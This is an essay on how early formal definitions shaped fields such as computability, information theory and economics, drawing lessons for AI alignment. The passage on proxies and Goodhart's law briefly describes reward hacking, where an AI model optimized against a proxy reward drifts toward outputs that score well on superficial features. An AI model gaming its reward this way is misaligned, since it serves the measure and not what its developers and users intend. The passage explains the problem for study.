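# How Early Formal Definitions Helped or Misled Scientific Fields, and What This Suggests for AI Alignment and Interpretability

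## What does it mean to formalize a problem?

Scientists often make progress on a vague question by restating it in mathematics. Physicists did this with warmth. Two people touching the same plate may disagree about how warm it is, but both can check its temperature with a thermometer. Measuring temperature also let physicists write laws such as the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume.

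Formalization went less smoothly in development economics. In the 1940s and 1950s, several economists argued that poverty persists because modern factories are profitable only at a large scale. A large factory needs many customers, and customers with money exist mainly where other modern factories already pay good wages. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan gave the example in 1943 of a shoe factory that takes 20,000 workers off the land. It would probably lose money on its own, but could be profitable if many other industries made similar investments at the same time. According to Paul Krugman's *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, economists of the time could model an economy only if no firm was big enough to influence prices, and economies of scale break that assumption. As economists came to expect a worked-out model behind every claim, they dropped the argument, and by the 1970s it seemed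 "not so much wrong as meaningless". They recovered it in the 1980s and 1990s, once they had tricks for modelling large firms. Krugman nonetheless thinks economists were basically right to insist on models.

Formalizing a concept or problem means replacing its informal version with mathematical objects, axioms or a criterion of success. Researchers in a young field often formalize their problem before they understand it well, and the formalization then steers what the field works on for decades. Researchers in two young fields of artificial intelligence (AI), alignment and interpretability, now face the choice of how to formalize their problems. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internals compute its outputs.

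Most of AI has managed without much theory. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen argues that engineers got this far by optimizing benchmark scores (results on standardized performance tests), and that alignment is different because it also concerns what systems must not do. Researchers can't tell from good scores in the tested settings what a system will pursue in other settings. If Nguyen is right, alignment researchers need clear concepts more than the rest of the field has, and choosing the right ones matters a good deal.

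### Three things a field can fix

A field can settle on a definition for a term. In 1936, Alan Turing defined a number as computable if a machine following a finite table of rules can write out its digits. Astronomers defined "planet", with much less mathematics, after they found Eris, an object more massive than Pluto. They could not say whether Eris was a tenth planet because the word had no accepted definition. The definition they adopted in 2006 excludes both Eris and Pluto.

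The natural way to check a definition is to compare what it covers with what people already called by that name, looking for things it wrongly includes or leaves out. Mathematicians also judge a definition by whether a theorem they value needs it. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (Werndl, 2009) discusses definitions adopted for this reason, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos called proof-generated. One of his examples concerns the conjecture that if a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is also continuous. The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are a counterexample. Each is continuous, but their limit is 0 for every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1, so it has a jump. The conjecture does hold if "converges" means that the largest gap between the function and the limit, over all x, shrinks to zero. Mathematicians call this uniform convergence, and it matters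 here because it makes the proof work.

A criterion of success states what would count as solving a problem, and it can do so without defining the underlying concept. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication (1948), the criterion is whether messages can be sent over a noisy channel at a given rate with an arbitrarily low probability of error. Engineers can tell whether they have met this standard, and mathematicians can prove whether it is achievable. The risk of using a criterion of success is that people can meet it without achieving its purpose.

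The third option is to write down axioms and work out what satisfies them. Expected utility theory starts from conditions on rational preference, for instance that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Kenneth Arrow listed conditions for a fair way of combining votes and proved that no method meets them all. Axioms are hard to judge individually, because each can look harmless while together they force a conclusion few people would have accepted at the start.

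The three overlap. PAC learning, a mathematical account of machine learning from 1984, defines "learnable" by way of a criterion of success.

### Carnap's account of explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how an exact concept replaces a vague one in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap called the process explication and set four requirements for the new concept, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2017), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, quote and examine:

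- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though "considerable differences are permitted".
- **Exactness.** Explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It is "useful for the formulation of many universal statements", meaning laws in an empirical science and theorems in logic.
- **Simplicity.** This comes last, as a way of choosing among candidates that do well on the rest.

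Temperature meets all four requirements well. What feels warmer usually has a higher temperature, thermometers provide rules for applying the concept, the gas law shows that it is fruitful, and both the rules and the law are simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that the requirements are matters of degree. On Carnap's view, an explication can be better or worse for some purpose, but none is the correct one.

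Carnap's example of fish shows how much a scientific concept can differ from the everyday concept it replaces. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled Piscis, that excludes whales. The two concepts do not even roughly coincide. Zoologists accepted the difference because they could state a greater number of general truths about Piscis than about any concept closer to the everyday one.

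Formalizing a term can also reveal that it has two meanings. Carnap distinguished two things scientists might mean when they say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. In the absolute sense, the probability of H given E exceeds some fixed threshold: P(H | E) > t. In the incremental sense, E raises the probability of H: P(H | E) > P(H). Suppose a positive test raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 15%. With a threshold of 90%, the test confirms the disease in the incremental sense but not in the absolute sense. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that some plausible assumptions about confirmation jointly imply that every statement confirms every other. This absurd result came from mixing the two senses, because some of the assumptions concern the absolute sense and others the incremental one. Carnap also mixed them in parts of his 1950 book, as he acknowledged in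 the preface to its second edition.

Similarity and fruitfulness are in tension, which Dutilh Novaes and Reck call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formal concept has to match the informal one closely enough to be about the same thing, but it is useful because it helps people see something the informal one did not. There is no general rule for how much mismatch to accept.

### Does an exact substitute change the subject?

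P. F. Strawson, a philosopher who worked by closely studying ordinary language, objected in 1963 that to answer a philosophical question with an exact scientific concept is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs Strawson's objection as a more careful argument than the complaint about relevance that readers often take it to be. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to side with either of them, so it seems that the plate is neither. If we replace warmth with temperature, the puzzle disappears, because we can measure the plate's temperature with a thermometer, and at least one of the two is mistaken about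 it. But we still haven't learned which step of the original argument was wrong, or why it looked right.

Carnap replied to Strawson by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a more precise instrument, and no one accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, who defends explication, pointed out in 2007 that the bacteriologist never had a question about the pocketknife, whereas Strawson's philosopher did have one about ordinary language. Carnap also argued that many traditional problems arise only from the imprecision of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears when restated precisely was never real. That may well be true of some problems, but someone has to show it for each one.

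So whether the objection matters depends on what people wanted from the old concept. Astronomers wanted a sensible classification of objects in the solar system, and they lost little by redefining "planet". People who care about the old concept for its own sake need an account of how the substitute relates to it, and Strawson thought that this account is what clarifies the old concept, even when the substitute is close. The account has to be partly informal because the old concept is informal, so no proof can establish that a formalization is good.

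Some philosophers go further and hold that formal definitions fail because they leave out meaning. Gordon Belot argued this about determinism, roughly the idea that the past fixes the future. He described two theories that have the same equations: ordinary electromagnetism, which is deterministic, and an invented theory of particles called "blips", which is not. Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall (2026), in *Deterministic Theories*, answer that the two theories differ mathematically. Certain solutions that look different on paper count as the same physical situation in electromagnetism but as different situations in the blip theory. Once a physicist writes down which solutions count as the same, a formal definition of determinism classifies both theories correctly. This seems a good answer to Belot, though someone had to understand the physics to notice what the equations alone had left out.

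### Proxies, Goodhart's law and worst-case guarantees

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what we care about and only partly matches it. Proxies can be very good. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared predictions by trained professionals with those of simple statistical formulas. In a typical study, counselors predicted students' first-year grades after a 45-minute interview. They also had the students' school grades, several aptitude test scores and a personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counselors.

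Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy, even one that predicts well, to stop tracking what it stands for once someone uses it as a target. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its usual wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if a college admitted students by Meehl's sort of formula, and applicants knew it, they would have good reason to drill for the one test it uses. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart noticed the pattern in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once people used them for control.

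Let M be the proxy and V the thing of value. M and V may rise together across all the outcomes observed so far, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that this does not show that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. The correlation describes past outcomes, and the policy may produce outcomes unlike any of them.

Something similar happens when developers train AI models. They cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, such as one built from human ratings. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), answers with higher rewards tend to be better early in training. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the reward, and superficial features mostly determine how those outputs score.

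Goodhart's law is a tendency, and some proxies remain useful even when heavily optimized. The outcome depends on the proxy's errors, which are the gaps between it and the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on these errors. If very large errors are rarer than very large values of the goal, picking high scores still finds good outcomes. As very large errors become relatively more common, the top scores increasingly reflect error, so further optimization achieves nothing and eventually does harm.

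A worst-case guarantee holds for every input or distribution the definition allows, however unlikely. The worst case can be far from the usual one. The simplest version of quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, needs about 25 million comparisons on average for a million items in random order, but about 500 billion if the list is already in order. Someone who must never be late has to plan for the second number, but almost everyone else would find it misleading. Worst-case guarantees appeal to people worried about Goodhart's law because no amount of optimization can find an exception to a statement that is true in every case. But the guarantee covers only the quantity in the theorem, so if that quantity is itself a proxy, the gap between it and the goal remains.

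### What counts as helping or misleading

A formalization helps a field if it lets people answer questions they couldn't answer before, or if it yields methods that people go on to use. It misleads a field if it leads researchers to drop questions they should have kept, or to draw wrong conclusions from the formal version. One formalization can do several of these things at once. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognized cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. Anyone who took their test scores as proof that they had learned what a cow looks like drew the wrong conclusion.

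Dropped questions are the hardest to assess. Krugman retells a friend's history of European maps of Africa. Early maps, based on travellers' reports, showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, but also regions whose inhabitants had mouths in their stomachs. As mapmakers raised their standards of evidence, they drew the coastline more accurately but left the interior blank, removing real rivers along with imaginary people. By the end of the nineteenth century, explorers had filled in the interior again, far better than before. Whether the higher standards had misled anyone therefore depends on when one asks.

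The historical evidence is limited to a few well-documented cases, which historians know because the formalizations became famous. Formalizations that a field tried for a few years and abandoned mostly went undocumented. We also judge in hindsight which of the questions a formalization left out look like losses. The founding work on computability, expected utility, information theory and social choice all dates from between 1936 and 1951, so these cases are hardly independent.

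We also don't know what a field would have done if it had approached formalization differently. Krugman blames part of the collapse of development theory on Albert Hirschman, whose influential 1958 book rejected the drive towards rigor. He may be right, but economists already wanted models and might have dropped the theory anyway. We can't check, because we can't observe how economics would have developed without the book.

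Case studies are better at refuting general claims than at supporting them. Werndl studied only the treatment of randomness in ergodic theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with the long-run behaviour of systems that evolve by fixed rules. She chose it partly because it already seemed not to fit Lakatos's account. This one case was enough to show that mathematicians have good reasons for definitions besides the needs of a proof, such as capturing an informal idea that helps to describe the natural world. But because she chose it partly for its apparent misfit, it is a poor guide to how common each kind of reason is.

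## Why did Turing's definition of computation succeed?

To check whether a statement built from "and", "or" and "not" is true whatever its parts mean, we can list every combination of true and false for the parts and work out whether the whole statement is true for each one. Anyone with enough paper can do this without understanding the statement. The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted a similar method for first-order logic, which can also express "for all" and "there exists". The method should determine in finitely many steps whether any given formula is provable. In 1928, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called this decision problem (in German, *Entscheidungsproblem*) the main problem of mathematical logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), they expected that such a method existed.

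A positive answer would not have required a definition of "method", because Hilbert could have shown people his method and they could have checked that it worked. A proof that no method exists has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Geometers had faced the same situation with the ancient problem of dividing any angle into three equal parts using a ruler and compass. Pierre Wantzel could prove in 1837 that this is impossible because everyone agreed on which moves the two tools allow.

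Logicians had only an informal idea of an effective method, which was a finite set of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The requirement that the person need no insight was too vague to use in a proof.

### The first candidates

Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, invented the lambda calculus, a notation for calculating by repeated substitution. He intended it as part of a new foundation for mathematics, but his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved that the full system contradicts itself. The part without the logical axioms survived, and Kleene found that he could define many functions of whole numbers in it. According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, Church proposed in late 1933 or early 1934 that the lambda calculus can define every function that people can calculate by an effective method.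 Kurt Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, thought the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and suggested writing down axioms for the generally accepted properties of calculation instead.

In lectures that spring, Gödel introduced the general recursive functions, which one calculates by substituting into a set of equations. For addition, the equations are x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Gödel was not convinced that this class covered every effective method either. He had reason to be careful, because a narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, had already proved too small. In 1928, Ackermann had described a function that anyone could calculate by rote but that was not primitive recursive.

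Church published his proposal in 1935, now in terms of general recursive functions, which Kleene proved are the same as the lambda-definable functions. In 1936, Church used the proposal to show that the answer to Hilbert's question is no. He presented the proposal as a definition, but the logician Emil Post objected that it was a hypothesis, and that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

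### Turing's clerk

Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) begins with what a person does when calculating. "Computer" was then a job title, and thousands of clerks calculated by fixed rules for businesses, governments and research establishments.

Turing imagined a clerk writing symbols on squared paper. He treated the paper as a single strip of squares, since he thought calculation never needs the second dimension. The clerk uses only finitely many different symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, we can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, so we have to compare them digit by digit. To see other squares, the clerk shifts attention along the strip by no more than a fixed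 distance at a time.

The clerk's next step depends on the visible symbols and on the clerk's state of mind, such as remembering to carry a one. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. Finally, he broke the work into steps so small that each changes at most one symbol.

Given these limits, a finite table can list what to do for every combination of state of mind and visible symbols, and a machine that follows the table can do the clerk's work. The machine need only read one square at a time, since it can examine several squares by taking more steps. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever, leaving every other square free for rough notes:

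| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| b | Print 0, move one square right | c |
| c | Move one square right | e |
| e | Print 1, move one square right | f |
| f | Move one square right | b |

This machine only ever meets blank squares, so its table doesn't need a column for the symbol it reads.

The assumption about states of mind is the easiest to doubt. Gödel objected in 1972 that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". Turing had offered a way to do without states of mind. The clerk could stop after every step and forget everything, as long as the clerk first wrote a note explaining how to continue. The note would replace the state of mind. Someone who couldn't write such a note would hardly be following fixed rules. Smith (2007), in *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, also argues that Gödel was rejecting a different claim, that human thought can never go beyond mechanical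 procedures. Gödel still accepted Turing's account of those procedures.

### A question no machine can answer

A machine's table is finite, so it can be written on a strip as a string of symbols. Turing described a universal machine that reads any other machine's table and follows it, much as a modern computer runs a program. One machine can therefore also answer questions about another, but Turing found some such questions that no machine can answer in every case.

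The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine will eventually stop. Martin Davis formulated it in the 1950s, but Turing had made a similar argument about whether a machine goes on printing digits forever. Suppose a machine H could always tell whether any machine M would stop on any input. We could then build a machine D that takes M's table and uses H to find out whether M would stop if given its own table as input. D runs forever if M would stop, and stops if M would not.

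When D is given its own table, D runs forever if H's answer is that D will stop, and stops if H's answer is that D will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such machine can exist.

To answer Hilbert's question, Turing showed how to write a formula for each machine that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. He had already proved that no machine can determine in every case whether another machine ever prints a 0. So no machine can determine in every case whether a formula is provable.

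Mathematicians later used the definition for other problems. In 1900, Hilbert had asked for a method to determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, building on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

All these proofs are about Turing machines. Concluding that no effective method exists also requires the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method.

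### Why logicians accepted the thesis

Turing's definition succeeded partly because very different definitions turned out to be equivalent to it. When Turing learned of Church's work, he added an appendix proving that his machines and the lambda calculus compute the same functions. Post independently described a worker who marks boxes and erases the marks, and later researchers added many other definitions, all of which define the same computable functions.

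The agreement between these definitions is good evidence that the class of computable functions doesn't depend on anyone's choice of notation. It is weaker evidence that the class matches the informal idea of computation, because all the definitions could leave out the same thing. The logician Georg Kreisel asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" The early definitions were also not very independent, since Church, Kleene and Gödel had discussed the problem together in Princeton.

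The other reason is that Turing explained why his definition should fit the ordinary idea of calculation. Church had argued that calculating a function amounts to proving its values one by one in a system of logic, and that the steps of such proofs are recursive. He supported the second claim mainly by pointing to known systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* quotes his reply to a logician named Pepis, who doubted the thesis, that a counterexample would require "an utterly new principle of logic". Someone might discover such a principle, but Turing's argument doesn't depend on which systems of logic people have invented so far, because a clerk would have to follow any new rules too. Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis, and Church agreed that it made the match "evident immediately".

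In 1946, Gödel remarked that Turing's work had given "an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", meaning one that doesn't depend on the choice of formal system. Provability does depend on that choice, because adding axioms lets one prove more, but stronger axioms don't make more functions computable. If a system proves each value of a function, a Turing machine can calculate the function by searching through the system's proofs one at a time.

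Turing thought that all arguments for the thesis were "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again*, argues that one can do better, using a technique Kreisel had applied to logical validity. The idea is to trap the informal concept between two exact ones:

1. If a function is general recursive, people can calculate it by an effective method. Its equations provide the instructions.
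2. If people can calculate a function by an effective method, it fits a very permissive definition due to Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii. They allowed symbols to sit in any network of cells, with a limit on the number of links from each cell. One step can rewrite and rewire a patch of the network up to some fixed size, which could be as large as a galaxy.
3. If a function fits the permissive definition, it is general recursive. This is a theorem.

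So all three classes are the same. Only the second step needs an argument. Turing's strip of squares has a fixed shape, whereas real clerks insert pages and throw others away. The permissive definition also covers inserting and discarding pages, and it's hard to think of a step-by-step method it would exclude that a person of limited abilities could follow.

Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, objects that the informal concept of computability had open texture, meaning that ordinary usage left some cases undecided. Before the 1930s, for example, ordinary usage didn't settle whether Ackermann's function was computable, since even for small inputs its values can have more digits than there are particles in the known universe. Smith agrees that mathematicians made a choice when they decided to ignore limits on time and paper, but holds that once they had done so, there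 was only one correct class of functions. He seems to be right. Turing was fortunate that Hilbert's problem had already made the informal concept much sharper than everyday talk of computing.

In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) accepts Church's thesis but thinks Turing's analysis is circular. Turing machines work with symbols, so we have to say which number each numeral stands for. If we gave even numerals to the machines that stop and odd numerals to the rest, a machine could solve the halting problem by reading the last digit. To exclude such notations, we have to require that people can compute what a numeral stands for, which uses the concept we were trying to define. This circularity is a problem for anyone who wants a complete definition of "computable" in simpler terms, but it doesn't affect the answer to Hilbert's question, because nobody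 doubts that people can read ordinary numerals.

### What the definition left out

Turing analysed what people can do by following rules, and some later writers have wrongly taken his theorems to limit every possible machine. If a machine took one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and kept halving the time, it would complete infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could therefore solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines by running each one and seeing whether it stopped. Whether anyone could build such a machine depends on the laws of physics.

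For people with real computers, the more important omission from Turing's definition was how long a computation takes. Checking a logical statement with n parts by listing every combination of true and false takes 2ⁿ lines. With 100 parts, a computer that checked a billion lines a second would need about 40 trillion years. Under Turing's definition, checking that statement is computable in the same sense as adding two numbers.

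In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how much computation it takes to decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols. Unlike Hilbert's original problem, this one is always solvable, because there are only finitely many strings to try, though their number grows exponentially with k. According to Zach, the letter did not influence how the field developed.

In the mid-1960s, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed calling a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, and this became the standard definition. A method runs in polynomial time if it takes at most c·nᵏ steps on any input of size n, for some fixed numbers c and k. Edmonds was working on the problem of pairing off as many people as possible, given a list of who is willing to work with whom. Forty people can pair off in about 3 × 10²³ ways, which is too many to try, but Edmonds found a method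 that runs in polynomial time.

Like Turing's definition, this one doesn't depend much on the choice of machine. A Turing machine is slower than an ordinary computer, but only by a polynomial factor. In 2003, the computer scientist Andrew Yao stated a general version of this claim, known as the extended Church-Turing thesis: if any device computes a function in T(n) steps, a Turing machine can do it in T(n)ᵏ steps for some fixed k. The extended thesis is less secure than the original because in 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer, although nobody knew of one for ordinary computers.

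The definition also let researchers relate problems that had seemed separate. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp showed that a polynomial-time method for any problem in a large group, including many in scheduling and routing, would yield such a method for all of them. Gödel's problem about short proofs belongs to this group. Cryptographers also use polynomial time to describe the attackers that a code has to withstand.

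Polynomial time is a rough description of what is practical. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless even for inputs of size 10, while one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps needs only about 22,000 steps for inputs of size 100,000. Examples this extreme are unusual. A more common problem is that the definition is based on the worst case, so it can exclude a method that is nearly always fast.

### The simplex method

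Suppose a factory has limited labour and materials, and its managers want to choose how much of each product to make to maximise profit. If costs and profits are proportional to quantities, this is a linear programming problem. The possible plans form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and if there is a best plan, one is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. In practice, the number of moves is usually a few times the number of constraints.

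In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty published problems on which Dantzig's version of the simplex method is extremely slow. The possible plans form a slightly squashed cube in n dimensions, and the method visits all 2ⁿ corners, or about 10¹⁵ with 50 unknowns. So Dantzig's version doesn't run in polynomial time.

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that a different approach, the ellipsoid method, does solve linear programming problems in polynomial time. But it was much slower in practice than the simplex method, which people went on using. Edmonds had warned in 1965 against letting a rigid criterion hold back useful methods that don't satisfy it. Still, the search for polynomial-time methods also produced one that was fast in practice, which Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984. Its successors now compete with the simplex method on large problems.

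It remained to explain why the simplex method works so well. In the early 1980s, researchers proved that some versions are fast on average over random problems, but real problems don't look random. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced a compromise in 2001, which they called smoothed analysis. They start with any problem x, even one chosen to be as hard as possible, and add a little random noise to its numbers. They then average the running time T over the noise and look for the x with the highest average:

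max over x of E[T(x + σg)]

Here g is the random noise and σ sets its size. When σ is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. As σ grows very large, the original problem hardly matters and the result gets close to an average over random problems.

Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, this quantity is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ. Small random changes to the numbers in problems like Klee and Minty's therefore usually make them much easier. Since real data contain measurement errors, this helps explain why people so rarely meet such problems. The explanation is incomplete, because many numbers in real problems are exactly zero, and adding noise would change them. A product that uses no steel, for instance, would then use a tiny positive or negative amount. The version that Spielman and Teng analysed also differs from those in most commercial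 software.

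## Where did Shannon's definition of information work, and where did it fail?

Turing's definition of computation matched an idea that logicians already shared. Twelve years later, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, defined information in a way that deliberately left out most of what people mean by the word. His definition has worked extremely well for communication engineers. Psychologists adopted it but mostly gave it up, and in cryptography a hidden assumption in it made good ciphers look worthless.

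### Before 1948

In the 1920s and 1930s, engineers had several results about sending messages that didn't fit together, and nobody could say how much bandwidth, or range of frequencies, a message required. In 1924, Harry Nyquist showed that sending telegraph signals at a given speed takes a certain bandwidth. In 1936, Edwin Armstrong showed that radio signals suffer less from noise if they use more bandwidth than they seem to need. Homer Dudley then built the vocoder, which transmits speech with much less bandwidth than the speech itself occupies by sending a few slowly changing control signals to a machine that imitates the speaker.

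Ralph Hartley proposed in 1928 to measure information as the logarithm of the number of messages a sender can choose from. A logarithm makes sense because two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one, and a second card squares the number of possible patterns, which doubles the logarithm. But Hartley did not account for noise or for some messages being more likely than others. Pierce, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell, recalls in *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973) "a confusing and confused world" in which Hartley's measure solved few of the hard problems.

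Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, kept the logarithm and added probabilities and noise. He also set meaning aside, writing that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". He reasoned that engineers have to design a telephone line before anyone knows what people will say on it. The line must work for every message someone might choose, so its design depends on the range of possible messages and how likely each one is.

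### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. We could use two binary digits for each letter, but it is better to give common letters short codes: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The average is then 1.75 digits per letter. No code can do better, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of the source, which Shannon defined as

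H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Shannon proved that entropy is the smallest average number of binary digits per letter needed to encode long messages. We can call this a task theorem, meaning one that shows a defined quantity is the exact limit on how well a practical task can be done. Shannon also derived the entropy formula from a few plausible conditions on a measure of uncertainty, but he thought the coding theorems were the real justification for his definitions.

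Noise makes things harder. Shannon considered a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through. But by the same reasoning, 500 bits a second would get through a channel that gets half of them wrong, and the receiver could do equally well by tossing a coin. The trouble is that the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon therefore subtracted the uncertainty that remains about the input X once the receiver has seen the output Y. In his example this is 81 bits a second, which leaves 919. The result is now known as the mutual information:

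I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce. If a channel flips each bit with probability 11%, equally likely zeros and ones achieve this maximum, and the input then has an entropy of 1 bit. After seeing the output, the receiver is still uncertain whether the bit was flipped. That uncertainty is −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89, or about 0.5 bits. Subtracting it from the input entropy gives a capacity of about half a bit per use.

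### The noisy-channel coding theorem

The obvious defence against noise is repetition. If we send each bit three times over this channel and the receiver takes a majority vote, the error rate falls from 11% to 3.4%. To get below one error in a million, we would have to send each bit 25 times. Pushing the error rate towards zero therefore seemed to require pushing the transmission rate towards zero as well.

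Shannon proved that at any rate below a channel's capacity, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as we like. On our channel, slightly more than two uses per message bit are enough, whether we want one error in a thousand or one in a trillion. To make errors rarer, we have to encode the message in longer blocks, and so wait longer. Above capacity, no code can make errors arbitrarily rare.

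Even specialists were slow to see what this meant. In a review that Pierce quotes, the mathematician Joseph Doob complained that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable".

The proof works by choosing a code at random:

1. Use the channel n times. About 11% of the bits will flip, and there are roughly 2^(n/2) likely patterns of flips. So the string that arrives could plausibly have come from about 2^(n/2) of the 2ⁿ possible strings.
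2. To send R message bits per use, choose 2^(Rn) strings at random as codewords, one for each message.
3. The chance that some wrong codeword is among the plausible ones is at most about 2^(Rn) × 2^(n/2) / 2ⁿ, which is 2^((R − 1/2)n). If R is below 1/2, this shrinks towards zero as n grows.
4. Since the average over all random codes is this good, at least one code must be. In fact nearly all of them are.

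Nobody could use such a code, because the sender and receiver would need to share a list of all its codewords. Sending 400 message bits in 1,000 uses of the channel would require 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, or about 10¹²⁰. Shannon admitted that following the proof was "generally impractical". Engineers knew that almost every code was good, but they could not write down a usable one.

### The search for codes

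Shannon's theory let engineers know how well they could hope to do. Pierce compared it to thermodynamics because it led ingenious people to stop inventing the communication equivalent of perpetual motion machines. He had also expected to derive practical methods mechanically from the mathematics, but he found that this usually failed when a problem was serious.

By 1948 Richard Hamming had a usable code, and Shannon included it in his paper. It adds three check bits to every four message bits. Each check bit is chosen so that a certain group of bits contains an even number of ones. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one. Hamming invented the code because relay computers kept making errors, not because of Shannon's theory. Algebraic codes dominated the next two decades, but according to *Channel Coding*, a history of the field, they turned out not to be the way to reach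 Shannon's limit.

Robert Gallager found a better approach in the early 1960s. He used very long blocks in which each check covers only a few bits. The receiver starts with a guess about every bit and repeatedly revises the guesses using the checks. Computers of the time were too slow for the method, and most researchers forgot about it for thirty years.

In 1993, Claude Berrou and colleagues announced turbo codes, which encode a message twice, the second time in a scrambled order. Two decoders exchange estimates until they settle on an answer. *Protograph-Based Low-Density Parity-Check Hadamard Codes* (2020) states that turbo codes came within 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit at one error per 100,000 bits, so they needed about 17% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Researchers soon rediscovered Gallager's codes. In 2001, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues reported one that came within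 0.04 decibels of the limit, so it needed about 1% more power than the minimum.

Erdal Arıkan's polar codes, published in 2009, were the first practical codes proven to reach the capacity of channels like our bit-flipping one. Arıkan combined pairs of bits so that one became harder to recover and the other easier. After many rounds, nearly every position in the block is either almost perfectly reliable or almost useless, and the reliable fraction is close to the capacity. The sender puts the message in the reliable positions and fixed bits in the rest. The gap to capacity closes only as the blocks grow, and at ordinary lengths polar codes with Arıkan's original decoder did worse than turbo codes. The 5G mobile standard uses Gallager's kind of code for data and polar codes for control signals.

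Capacity was a good target because transmission rate and error rate are close to what engineers want, which left little room for Goodhart's law. But it left out delay and computation. Chung's best code, for example, used blocks of ten million bits, and a phone call producing 10,000 coded bits a second would take about 17 minutes to fill one.

### The bandwagon

Shannon's theory became famous quickly. Warren Weaver, an official at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote a popular introduction, and a 1949 book combined it with Shannon's paper. The book sold 6,000 copies in four years, according to *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter from a biography of Shannon. Weaver recognized that the theory dealt only with how accurately symbols are transmitted, but he thought it would also help explain how they convey meaning and influence people.

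*TMI*, another chapter of the biography, describes how far the enthusiasm for information theory went. In 1953, *Fortune* magazine suggested that progress and security might depend more on applying the theory than on demonstrating Einstein's famous equation in bombs and power plants. In 1955, the chairman of the radio engineers' information theory group asked whether its members should expand into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

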